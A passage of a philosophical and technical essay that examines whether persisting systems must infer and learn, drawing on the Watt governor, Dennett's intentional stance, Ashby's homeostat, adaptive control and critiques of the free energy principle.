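Philosophers have long argued over whether the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine, contains any representation of what it regulates. A spindle geared to the engine's flywheel carries two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. As the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens again.

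In 1995, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used the governor to challenge the view that the mind is a kind of digital computer. A computer doing the same job might measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and then adjust the valve. The governor doesn't have these separate steps. Its arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and van Gelder argued that representation, the idea of one thing standing for another, is too simple to describe their relationship. On this view, the equations of motion explain how the governor works without representations.

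The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the speed of the flywheel. The angle carries information about the speed, since the arms settle higher when the engine runs faster. This view does not require the governor to compute a posterior. The remaining dispute is whether describing the angle as a representation helps to explain anything.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, tested how far such a description could go by treating the governor as a system that predicts its own observations. The observer supposes that the governor observes the angle of its arms, that this angle reflects a hidden state of the engine plus some noise, and that the hidden state returns to a target angle at a rate α. At equilibrium, the governor's best estimate of the hidden state is the one that minimises

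P × (angle − estimate)² + Q × α² × (estimate − target)²

Here P is the weight given to the observation and Q the weight given to the expectation. The minimum is at a weighted average:

estimate = (P × angle + Qα² × target) / (P + Qα²)

Suppose P and Q are both 1, the target is 30 degrees and the observed angle is 35 degrees. If α is 0.1, the estimate is 34.95 degrees, which is close to the observed angle. If α is 10, the estimate is 30.05 degrees, so the observation has almost no effect.

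Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is very large, which fixes the estimate at the target. The governor can then reduce the remaining error only by acting, and it changes its action in proportion to

−P × (angle − target)

They then choose P to be inversely proportional to the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. With one more constant chosen to fit, this gives the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

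The match is exact, but much of it comes from the choice of constants. In this reading, a heavier flywheel means a less precise observation, although the weight doesn't make the angle harder to measure. The attributed belief also does very little, because while the load on the engine stays the same, the governor "believes" that its arms are at the target angle, whatever their actual angle.

Baltieri and colleagues present the derivation partly as a warning. They call it a category mistake to look for the predictive model inside the governor, because the noise and the value of α represent the observer's uncertainty and assumptions. One could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They compare reading the model literally to thinking that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the right force. Because almost any system can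 be described as reducing prediction error, they doubt that the description explains much about cognition, but they consider it a useful mathematical tool for connecting results from different fields.

### The intentional stance

Even if a belief is only an observer's description, it may help the observer predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on this idea, and in *True Believers* (1981) he describes three strategies for predicting behaviour. In the *physical stance*, one predicts from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as intended, so that an alarm clock will ring at the set time whether it contains springs or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will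 act accordingly.

The intentional stance works for people, most animals and chess computers. A chess computer won't take a knight if it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. Dennett extends the stance to clams and thermostats, and even to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. He argues that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" really is a believer, and that being a believer requires nothing more. Whether the stance succeeds is an objective matter, but we can see the beliefs only by adopting it.

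*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) expresses part of this idea mathematically. It considers only a system's outward behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs and outputs. An observer imagines an environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. This imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and goal together. The observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if its behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once in that environment.

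Every system has such a reading. For example, if success is impossible, all behaviour is equally good. A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour must be the *only* best one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a system can meet this requirement if and only if it never behaves randomly. For any such system, one can imagine an environment in which the first departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. The thermostat then "believes" that it will fail permanently unless it heats after every reading of 2 or less and switches off after every higher one. Random behaviour can't be the only best behaviour, because it is a mixture of non-random behaviours that would do equally well.

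These results show that a system's behaviour is always the best way to achieve some goal, which undermines any attempt to identify agents by that test. McGregor and colleagues doubt that any test of behaviour could separate agents from non-agents, even in principle.

They also found that the attributed beliefs can always change over time according to a version of Bayes' rule, as long as nothing restricts the system's possible behaviour. But the system has to update as if it had not yet succeeded, even if it has. Suppose the first step brings success nine times in ten, and the system can't tell whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if the first step succeeded, but only action B will work if it failed. The first step probably succeeded, but the system needs only one success, so it should choose B. This raises its overall chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent. An observer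 would therefore read the system as certain that it had failed so far, even though it had probably succeeded.

The rule can fail for systems without memory, which are the kind step 4 covers. In a puzzle called the absent-minded driver, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look identical and the driver can't remember having passed one. Making the same choice at every exit always fails, because the driver either leaves at the first exit or passes both. The best memoryless strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds one time in four.

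Suppose the driver has passed the first exit. An observer who updates the attributed beliefs concludes that the next exit is the right one and that the driver should certainly take it. But the driver tosses the coin again, so the reading that explained the driver's behaviour at the first exit fails at the second. The best reactive agent for a task does not always act as if it were updating beliefs about that task.

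### What makes a reading substantial

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't identify which readings are better, and suspect that the answer involves a system's limited resources. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could score readings numerically or study all of a system's possible readings together, but the 2025 paper does neither.

A substantial reading of a system as making inferences should assign different beliefs to different states, which excludes the doorstop. The beliefs should also depend on what the system observes, which excludes the timer. Neither condition requires the beliefs to be true. To test for that, one can use Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method of scrambling the match between a system and its surroundings and seeing whether the system survives less well.

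Baltieri and colleagues identify a different kind of triviality in their work on the internal model principle. They call a model trivial if the system it models consists of a copy of the model and a remainder, and the two never affect each other. In this sense, a watch is a trivial model of a second watch and the weather taken together, and it gives information about only the second watch.

The thermostat in the unpredictable room has beliefs that vary, depend on its readings and are true. We can still ask what these beliefs add to a description of its switch. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a test he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else, but in each case the animal wants food and does what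 it thinks will provide it. Describing the animal in terms of beliefs and desires therefore reveals a pattern that a description of its chemistry would miss. The workings of one switch already explain everything a thermostat does, so there is nothing left for beliefs to unify.

None of these tests shows that a system computes a posterior. As McGregor and colleagues point out, attributing a belief to a system, in their sense, means claiming that it behaves consistently with the belief, not that it reasons about it. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without ever considering that the square of the number is 49. They suggest that the form in which a system handles information helps explain its delays and errors. For example, a system that works through possibilities one at a time might take longer when there are more of them, whereas a lookup table need not. Evidence of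 this kind, or inspecting the mechanism directly, could support the claim that a system computes a posterior.

A reactive system can pass Bennett's test. A chess program that chooses each move from the current position alone has no more memory than a thermostat. But it can threaten a rook in many positions and by many different moves, and a player who assumes that it wants to win can predict many of those moves without knowing anything about its code.

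## Whether a changing environment forces learning

edbs claims that persisting requires a capacity to learn. This claim depends on step 5, that every fixed rule eventually fails in a changing environment.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. Räz argues that an agent must have control over its behaviour, and that this control belongs to the agent only if the agent acquired it by learning. The argument is about what counts as an agent, so it doesn't settle whether a system that never learns could persist. Räz also grants that successful behaviour need not depend on learning.

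### Tracking and learning

A thermostat that turns up the heat on a colder night is only *tracking*, or applying a fixed rule to a changing state. If that rule stops working, for example because someone replaced the heater, the thermostat needs to learn a new one.

The line between the two depends on how one describes the system. Engineers call control adaptive when the controller adjusts its own settings as it runs. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, describe it as a method for processes whose properties are unknown or changing. But if one counts the adjustable settings as part of the controller's state, the whole controller follows one fixed rule. Ashby made this point about his own learning machine in *Design for a Brain*, where he wrote that it differs from an ordinary stable system only if one looks at the regulated quantities and leaves out the settings.

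So "no fixed rule can last" can't be true of every rule, since a rule for learning is also a rule. Step 5 has a definite meaning only if we decide beforehand which quantities count as settings. The natural choice is those that stay constant for long periods between changes. Some cases remain unclear, such as the integrator, whose stored value changes every minute but can also settle permanently.

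### How much change a fixed rule can bear

Let *a* be 1.2 in the one-variable system, and let a factor b multiply the effect of each action:

next state = 1.2 × present state + b × action + disturbance

The controller's action is always −0.7 times the state, so each minute the state is multiplied by 1.2 − 0.7b. Deviations die out if this factor is between −1 and 1, which is true for b between about 0.29 and 3.14. The table shows how far disturbances of up to 1 can drive the state.

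| b | State is multiplied by | Furthest from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.06 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 10 |
| −1 | 1.9 | no limit |

With a viable set from −4 to 4, the safe range narrows to between 0.64 and 2.79. The system still survives if its actions lose a third of their strength or become two and a half times as strong. Replacing 0.7 with a different multiplier would move the range of b over which deviations die out, but the top of that range would always be 11 times the bottom. When *a* is 2, the top is only three times the bottom, so a rule can tolerate less change when the system's deviations grow faster.

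The system survives a change in b from 0.7 to 2.7 but not a change from 1 to −1, although the two changes are the same size. When b is −1, every action pushes the state the wrong way, and a steady disturbance of 1 takes the system out of its viable set in three minutes, compared with four minutes without any control. Whether a change reverses what an action does matters more than how large the change is. Reversing the sensor has the same effect, because the controller then responds to a deviation as if it were on the other side of zero.

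Even a reversal doesn't strictly require learning. Consider a memoryless rule that acts by −1.2 times the state when the state is within 1 of zero, and by +1.2 times the state when it is further out. If b is 1 and the system starts within 1 of zero, each action cancels the old deviation and the state stays within 1. If b changes to −1, the action adds to the deviation, and the state can reach 3.4. The second part of the rule then applies and, because the effect is reversed, brings the state back to within 1. No learning is needed because a state beyond 1 is a sign that the effect has reversed, and the rule already specifies the right response.

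This works for one reversal. If b returns to 1 while the state is beyond 1, the outer half of the rule drives the state ever further out, and the system is certain to fail. A controller with a two-position switch does better. It acts by −1.2 times the state in one position and +1.2 times in the other, and changes position whenever the state is beyond 1. After each reversal the state goes no further than 3.4, then stays within 1 until the next reversal. The system can fail only if the effect reverses again during the minute when the controller is correcting the last reversal. Although the switch stores only one bit, it counts as learning here because it makes a lasting change to the rule.

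An environment can also change too quickly for any learner to cope. If the effect of an action might reverse in any minute without warning, then in the worst case every action pushes outwards. The best policy is then to do nothing, but that also fails when *a* is 1.2. Learning helps only if the new conditions last long enough for the agent to use what it has learned.

### Probing in both directions

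For some years, control engineers doubted whether a smooth adaptive controller could work at all without knowing which way its actions push. Stephen Morse conjectured that none could stabilise every system of a certain simple kind, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts, and in 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum proved him wrong. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give a version of the solution for a single variable in continuous time:

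action = k sin(√k) × state

Here k is a running total of the squared state, so it rises faster the further the state is from zero. As k rises, the multiplier swings between positive and negative, with larger swings each time. Eventually the multiplier has the right sign and is large enough to drive the state to zero, and k stops rising.

A system can die during the search. Suppose deviations grow at a rate of 20 per cent a minute, the state starts at 1 with k at zero, and there are no further disturbances. If the multiplier starts with the right sign, the state never gets beyond about 1.04, but if it starts with the wrong sign, the state reaches 7.3 before it turns back. A system with a viable set from −4 to 4 would have died before then, even though the theorem holds and the state would have returned to zero.

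Nussbaum's method was designed for an effect whose sign is unknown but constant. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) cites a 2019 counterexample showing that this kind of probing can fail when there are several variables or the effect keeps changing. Other methods handle some of those cases.

### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a machine that coped with reversals by trial and error. The *homeostat*, finished in 1948, has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet turns from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three, which pushes their magnets. Depending on how the units are connected, the magnets either return to the centre after a push or drive each other to their extremes.

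A stepping switch with 25 positions sets connections in each unit. Ashby took the values for these positions from a table of random numbers, and the whole machine has 390,625 combinations of switch positions. While a unit's magnet is more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds. When the magnet returns within that range, the switch stops and the machine keeps those connections.

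In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection. The magnet went past its limit, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the first unit's effect on the second, and the machine became stable again after reversing the second unit's effect on the first. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine reached connections that were stable with the fibre in place but became unstable when he removed it.

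Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose wires to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft, have been crossed. The autopilot would increase every roll until the aircraft crashed. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger changes in its connections until one of them levelled the wings.

The homeostat learns without a model. It keeps no estimate of what has changed and does not predict what a new setting will do. Conant and Ashby (1970) later concluded that a brain must learn by forming models to regulate successfully and efficiently. The homeostat shows that random search can be enough when the problem is small, but Ashby calculated how slow it becomes when one setting must suit many environments. Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine takes a second on average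 to find one that suits a single environment. Finding a setting that suits three environments at once would take 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty would take more than 300 billion years.

The machine could instead adapt to each environment in turn, but it would lose its old settings and have to start from nothing when an earlier environment returned. It also has to survive its mistakes. If an action releases a spring that wrecks the machine at once, no growing deviation can trigger a change. Ashby pointed out that animals have the same weakness, which is why traps work and why a poison without taste or smell is more dangerous than bitter strychnine. The machine must also begin its search for new settings well before it reaches the limit of survival. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who felt no pain, whose mother had several times smelt burning and found her leaning against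 a hot stove.

Ashby argued that living organisms must contain something like the homeostat's switches, because they change from one regular way of behaving to another by trial and error. This argument assumes that animals learn and infers what must happen inside them when they do, so it doesn't establish that a changing environment forces them to learn.

### Shkolnikov's simulation

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested what happens when a population has to find its own rule and that rule later fails. The experiment used a simulated body moving around a virtual Petri dish. The paper proposes a component for AI systems that would decide whether to continue, stop or change what they are doing.

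The dish contains food, a second source that is not food at first, and a longer-range signal that gives a rough estimate of where the food is. A weak built-in force pushes the body towards the estimated location, and a controller adds its own force. In the worlds where it can sense, the controller is a linear rule with twenty adjustable numbers. Each controller operates the body until an internal clock runs out, and the clock runs twenty times more slowly near food. A mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller then takes over the same body.

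No controller receives a reward, a score, or a reading of its remaining time. Selection works only through how long controllers last, since those that keep the body near food survive longer and are copied more often. Each condition had 2,048 lineages running in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes, and Shkolnikov repeated it with three random seeds. The main measure is the share of time spent near enough to the food to slow the clock, averaged over the last twenty lifetimes.

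In the first world, the built-in force already brought the body close to the food. Selection produced an almost constant backward push, which kept the body too slow to turn and held it just inside the feeding region. A constant force with no sensor input gave the same improvement, so the evolved push was blind action. A hand-built controller that used the sensors did better, but that solution never evolved in the population.

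Shkolnikov then let the estimate become outdated as the food moved. The best constant push now kept the body near food 40.5 per cent of the time. The three evolved populations started at about 3 per cent and reached 68.4, 74.0 and 85.6 per cent, all above the hand-built controller's 67.4 per cent. They relied on the local signal that showed the direction of the food, and their performance fell sharply when Shkolnikov removed it. In populations whose controllers lasted equally long regardless of location, performance stayed below that of the best constant push.

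The third world tested step 5 most directly. After the populations had learned to use the signal, Shkolnikov swapped its left and right but left the food as it was. Populations whose rules he had frozen steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. In the three populations that could still vary, time near food also collapsed at first, but a rule with the opposite sign then spread, and all three ended above the 40.5 per cent mark. These populations could also evolve the size of their mutations. The capacity to vary was not enough by itself, since of two versions with a fixed mutation size, one stayed near zero in every run and the other reached 44.2, 53.1 and 4.8 per cent.

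A change of food source did less damage. When the second source became the food instead of the first, frozen populations still reached 43.3, 17.3 and 19.8 per cent, against 80.2, 54.0 and 71.5 per cent for those that could adapt. The old rule often still worked when the strength of the motor or the size of the food changed. The same pattern appears in the one-variable system, where a fixed rule works across a wide range of strengths but fails after a reversal.

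However, the evidence is limited. It comes from a single author, who used one kind of simulated body and a very small controller. The 2,048 lineages in a run share a world and a stream of random numbers, so Shkolnikov counts only three independent results per condition. That is enough to show that recovery can happen, but too few to compare methods of adaptation reliably. The simulation also can't show an agent dying because it failed to learn. Whenever a controller expires, another replaces it, so even a population that rarely finds food continues indefinitely.

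### Who has to learn, and how quickly

No individual controller in Shkolnikov's simulation learns. Each keeps the same twenty numbers throughout its life, and the population changes because some controllers last longer than others. In the third world, therefore, individuals with fixed rules fail, and learning occurs across the lineage instead.

Whether this division of labour works depends on how often the environment changes compared with how long individuals live. Suppose the effect of some action reverses once in a thousand lifetimes. Only about one individual in a thousand will live through a reversal, and the rest can manage with the rule they were born with. The lineage, however, is certain to meet one eventually. If one member in a million carries the opposite rule by mutation, a population of a billion bacteria has about a thousand that will do well after the reversal, while a herd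 of a thousand animals has only a 0.1 per cent chance of containing one. Large populations of short-lived organisms can therefore rely on natural selection in place of much individual learning, but small populations of long-lived ones have a greater need for individuals that learn.

An individual has to learn when a reversal occurs during its life and its ancestry has not prepared it for the change. Ashby described an experiment in which Marina cut two muscles that move a monkey's eye and reattached them the wrong way round, so that the muscle that used to turn the eye outwards now turned it inwards. When the wound had healed, both eyes still moved together. The monkey's nervous system had evidently adjusted, as the homeostat did when Ashby reversed its connections.

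A change within an organism's lifetime can also be too brief to classify easily. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that lives attached in a tube, at first ignores a cloud of carmine particles. It then bends away, briefly reverses the current that draws the particles in, and finally contracts into its tube. If particles are still arriving when it comes out again, it contracts at once. It responds differently to the same particles, so something inside it has changed. Whether this is learning or just tracking how long the irritation has lasted depends on how long the new response persists, and a description that covers ten or fifteen minutes is too short to settle the question.

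Lineages can adapt to dangers that kill individuals before they can learn. If eating a certain berry kills at once, no animal can learn to avoid it by trying it, but a population can come to avoid it as the animals that dislike its taste leave more offspring. Against such threats, a fixed aversion protects an animal better than the ability to learn by trial and error.

Step 5 also overlooks that a changing environment can kill agents that learn. The homeostat has 390,625 combinations of settings, and if none of them suits its surroundings, it will keep searching until something breaks. For any learning system, one can imagine a change that is too large or too fast, or whose first effect is fatal. If "the environment keeps changing" means that every possible change will eventually happen, the argument implies that no agent can last, whether or not it learns.

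A system in a changing environment must learn to persist only if every fixed rule available to it would fail under some change that could happen within the period, while a system that changes its rule would survive all of those changes. Whether this holds depends on which fixed rules are available. A system using the memoryless rule with two zones survives a reversal that kills one using a simpler rule, though someone or something had to build in the right response beforehand. A bacterium in Byrnes's uniform environment doesn't meet the condition, and neither does a thermostat whose heater always heats. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes settings in which the best agents never stop learning, but an agent can fall well short of the best and still survive.

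## What the free energy principle proves about persisting systems

The more formal papers edbs listed in the LessWrong thread are *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022). According to the 2022 paper, many theories in biology address what things must do in order to exist, whereas the free energy principle addresses the question "if things exist, what must they do?" Step 3 is a claim about what things must do in order to exist, so a proof about what they must do if they exist may not support it.

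### Surprisal and the steady state

The derivation starts with a state x that describes everything of interest, both the thing and its surroundings, and changes according to

rate of change of x = flow at x + random fluctuations

The flow is the part of the motion that depends on the present state. The derivation then assumes that the system has a steady state, meaning that across many copies of the system, the share of copies in each region stays the same even though every copy keeps moving. Let p(x) be the steady-state probability density. The *surprisal* of a state is −ln p(x), which is low for states that the system often occupies and high for rare ones.

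A standard result from statistical physics then says that, leaving out a correction term,

flow = −Γ × slope of surprisal + Q × slope of surprisal

Γ is the strength of the fluctuations. The first term moves the system towards more probable states, and the second circulates it among equally probable states.

The case of a single variable shows that saying a system moves down its surprisal only restates how it moves, because the surprisal is calculated from the motion. If a deviation x fades at a rate k, the steady state is a bell curve with variance Γ/k, and its surprisal is kx²/(2Γ) plus a constant. The slope of the surprisal is kx/Γ, and multiplying it by −Γ gives −kx, which is the original flow. If deviations grow, there is no steady state and the result doesn't apply. The theory therefore doesn't cover a broom falling off a palm, though it may cover a broom together with a hand that balances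 it.

### The blanket

The next step is to divide x into the internal states of the thing, the external states of its surroundings, and a set of states between them called a *Markov blanket*. The blanket is the statistical boundary in edbs's account of an agent. Given the blanket's state, the internal states carry no further information about the external states. The 2022 paper divides the blanket into *sensory* states, which internal states don't influence, and *active* states, which external states don't influence. In a bacterium, it counts the membrane as sensory states and the protein filaments beneath the membrane as active states.

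The definitions of "sensory" and "active" states require less than the names suggest. In deriving Newton's laws, Friston's 2019 monograph treats an object's position as its active state and its momentum as its sensory state. A planet therefore has both, although nothing in it turns observations into actions. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) adds that the set of sensory states or the set of active states may even be empty. A thing can therefore have a blanket without anything a biologist would call a sense organ.

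### A room behind a wall

*Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) works out the remaining steps for the case where all the states together follow a bell-shaped distribution. The calculation is short enough to do by hand for an unheated room, its outer wall and the air outdoors.

Measure each temperature as a deviation from its own average. The wall's deviation, b, is typically 1 degree. For a given b, the outdoor deviation averages 2b with a typical scatter of 1 degree, and the room's deviation averages b/2 with a typical scatter of half a degree. The two scatters are unrelated, so the wall is a Markov blanket between the room and the outdoors. The blanket also shows up as a zero in the inverse of the table of variances and covariances:

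| | Outdoors | Wall | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Wall | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Room | 0 | −2 | 4 |

When the wall is 2 degrees above its average, the room is on average 1 degree above its own and the outdoors 4 degrees above. The *synchronisation map* takes the average internal state for a given blanket state to the average external state for the same blanket state. Here it takes a room deviation of m to an outdoor deviation of 4m, whatever the wall's temperature.

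In 2019, Friston wrote that the existence of a map from the most likely internal state to the most likely external state "is assured", because each blanket state comes with one of each. Da Costa and colleagues show that the map also requires any two blanket states with the same average internal state to have the same average external state. A perfectly insulated room fails this condition because its average temperature is the same whatever the state of the wall, while the average outdoor temperature is not. Insulation is one way to persist without observing anything, and in this case it also removes the grounds for attributing inference to the room. Such failures are exceptional, because if the connection strengths are random, the map exists with probability 1 as long as there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables.

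### Variational free energy

Each internal state can now stand for a belief about the outside. In the example, a room deviation of m stands for the belief that the outdoor deviation is 4m, give or take 1 degree. Call this belief q. Its *variational free energy* is

F = D[q, p(external | blanket)] − ln p(blanket, internal)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) under q. It measures how far the belief is from the correct one and is zero only when they are identical. The second term is the surprisal of the blanket and internal states together. Since the divergence is never negative, F is never less than this surprisal. Statisticians use F to find approximate answers when Bayes' rule is too hard to apply exactly, because they can lower it without knowing the correct belief.

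For the room, apart from a constant,

F = (4m − 2b)²/2 + b²/2 + 2(m − b/2)²

The table gives the values when the wall is 2 degrees above its average.

| Room | Outdoor temperature it stands for | Divergence | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

A room at 2 degrees will usually cool towards 1, and an observer can describe this as the room correcting an overestimate of the outdoor temperature. But surprisal and free energy are lowest in the same row of the table, so leaving out the divergence would not change the account of where the room's temperature goes.

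The central result of the 2019 monograph goes further by defining q as the correct belief. This makes the divergence zero, so free energy equals surprisal and any flow that reduces one reduces the other. Friston grants that one could read this as a "mathematical 'sleight of hand'". In 2022, Friston and colleagues noted that this differs from ordinary statistics, where improving a belief means only reducing the divergence. They asked whether the talk of inference was then just "teleological window-dressing".

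They answer that the resemblance to inference is closer than this derivation suggests. If the fluctuations are smooth, one can describe a state by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on. When there are no active states, the most likely path of the internal states then follows the same equations as a Bayesian filter, which engineers use to track a hidden quantity from a stream of noisy data. The match is exact when the flow is linear and otherwise good over short times. The mathematical connection is real, but it concerns the form of the equations, which a passive system can also have.

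The beliefs also belong to the *average* internal state for a given blanket state. Da Costa and colleagues state that the attributed belief is correct only when the internal state is at that average. The room's actual temperature scatters around the average by half a degree, which the map multiplies by 4 into an error of 2 degrees, although the belief is supposed to be good to within 1. Over time, the mean squared error of the attributed estimate is 5, the same as from always guessing the average outdoor temperature. A statistician who knew only the room's temperature would multiply it by 2 instead and get a mean squared error of 3. The 2022 paper avoids the problem for what it calls precise particles, large things whose own fluctuations average out to almost nothing.

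### Reading motion as action

The treatment of action is similar. In the bell-shaped case, the average active and internal states for a given sensory state minimise free energy. Da Costa and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted sum of squared deviations from a set point. Engineers design controllers to minimise this kind of sum, including the common type that responds to an error, its running total and its rate of change.

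However, the set point is just the system's average state, and the weights come from the steady state. Suppose the active state averages −0.8 whenever the sensory state is 1. An observer can call this a correction, but an average of +0.8 would minimise free energy just as well, because the average of a bell curve is always its most probable value. So the reading fits a mechanism that moves with a disturbance as well as it fits a thermostat that opposes one.

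For precise particles, the 2022 paper extends the reading to planning. The most likely course of action is the one with the least *expected free energy*, which is the sum of two terms. *Risk* is the difference between the external states the action is expected to lead to and the states the system's surroundings are usually in, which the paper treats as the system's preferences. *Ambiguity* is the uncertainty that would remain about sensory states even if the external states were known. Such a system looks as if it prefers familiar outcomes and informative situations, and avoids dark rooms. But the derivation shows that expected free energy equals the negative log probability of the path. A system with almost no noise takes its most probable path, and the two terms describe that path, so the result does not support the claim that agents must observe.

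### Persistence is a premise

The derivation starts by assuming that the thing has a steady state, and therefore that it persists. Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2025) write in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* that, under the principle, an object is stable because it persists, which reverses the usual explanation that it persists because it is stable.

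Step 3 doesn't follow from the claim that everything that persists looks as if it makes inferences. It does follow that anything that doesn't look that way can't persist, but this would support step 3 only if a system without senses failed to look as if it made inferences. The unheated room has no thermometer, heater or controller, and it still looks as if it makes inferences. The derivation is also symmetrical, as Friston and colleagues point out, so one can equally describe the outdoor air as inferring the temperature of the room.

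Now put seedlings in the room and a thermostat on the wall. If someone removes the thermostat in winter, the seedlings die and the room settles into a colder steady state. If that steady state has a blanket and a synchronisation map, the principle applies to the room of dead seedlings exactly as it did to the room of live ones. Nothing in the mathematics marks the temperatures from 10 to 30 °C as the ones that matter. (The theorem for embodied agents by Virgo and colleagues does include a set of good states, which the observer has to specify.)

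Friston and colleagues also correct the common belief that the principle explains how living things resist disorder. They write that nothing in the derivation before they introduce precise particles implies that a system has low entropy, and that the derivation up to that point applies equally to candle flames and concierges. A system can therefore satisfy the principle while moving through a very wide range of states, which step 2 says an agent can't survive.

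### A boundary may not be a blanket

The assumption of a blanket is more demanding than it looks. In a 2021 technical critique of an early version of the principle, Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that neither of two conditions it had treated together implies the other. The first is that internal and external states don't influence each other directly, and the second is that they are statistically independent given the blanket.

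A more realistic version of the room shows how a physical boundary can fail to be a Markov blanket. The weather varies at random, the wall's temperature moves towards the outdoor temperature, and the room's moves towards the wall's, all at the same rate. Influence runs only from the weather to the wall and from the wall to the room. When the wall is 4 degrees above average, the outdoors is on average 4 degrees above too, and the room 3. But if the wall is at 4 degrees and the room is only at 2, the best estimate for the outdoors rises to 5.3 degrees above average. If the room is also at 4, the estimate falls to 2.7. A cool room behind a warm wall indicates that the wall has only just warmed up, so it is probably hotter outside. The room holds information about the weather that the wall's present temperature doesn't, so the wall is not a Markov blanket.

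Conversely, Da Costa and colleagues give an example in which the internal and external states directly influence each other, yet are independent once the blanket state is known.

In their reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr accepted that neither condition implies the other. They said that the principle covers only systems that meet both, and that this restriction was missing from earlier papers. They then gave a sufficient form of flow, in which the circulating part never links the internal and active states to the sensory and external ones. They also noted that the 2019 monograph contains at least one technical error.

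Biehl and colleagues had also observed that the divergence between the attributed belief and the correct one can be arbitrarily large. The reply was that they had used actual internal states where the principle refers to average ones, a distinction that one of the early papers had not made either. With this distinction the mathematics holds, but the claim is narrower because it applies only to average internal states. In the first version of the room, the room's average temperature for a given wall temperature encodes a perfect estimate, while its actual temperature encodes a poor one.

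In 2022, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined how many systems meet the conditions, using linear systems with weak connections and random noise. These are about the simplest systems the principle could cover, yet only a very narrow range qualified. Those that did had no asymmetry between perception and action, although living things usually have one. The two rooms fit this finding. In the simplest dynamics that produce the first room's table, the wall influences the outdoors as strongly as the outdoors influences the wall. In the second room the influence runs one way, and the blanket is lost.

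They also objected to a step that treats the motion of the average state as the average motion. Suppose the first room follows the simplest downhill flow, with Γ equal to 1 and no circulation, so that its temperature changes by 2b − 4m degrees an hour. When the wall is at 2 and the room is at its average for that wall temperature, which is 1, this rate is zero. But a wall at 2 cools by 2 degrees an hour on average, so the corresponding average room temperature falls by 1 degree an hour. The equation that supposedly describes the average moving down its free energy therefore gives the wrong rate.

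Two comments on the critique followed the same year. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) derived the conditions under which connections between states produce a blanket when the steady state is bell-shaped. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted the critics' results, including an ambiguity about the motion of the average, but denied that these results undermine the principle.

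In a 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues use whole histories in place of momentary states, which may be the better answer. If we know the wall's temperature at every moment since the start, and how the room and the weather began, the room's history adds no information about the weather. This separation follows directly from the lack of direct influence between the room and the weather, and it doesn't require a steady state. Using histories also changes what the blanket is, because it must now include the membrane's history rather than just its state at one instant.

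According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), authors in most of this literature assume that a blanket exists and specify in advance where it lies. Testing the assumption in an organism would require recording its internal states, its surroundings and the interface between them over time, and checking whether the independence holds. In 2021 Da Costa and colleagues still listed accounting for data from real organisms as an outstanding challenge.

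### Steady states and living history

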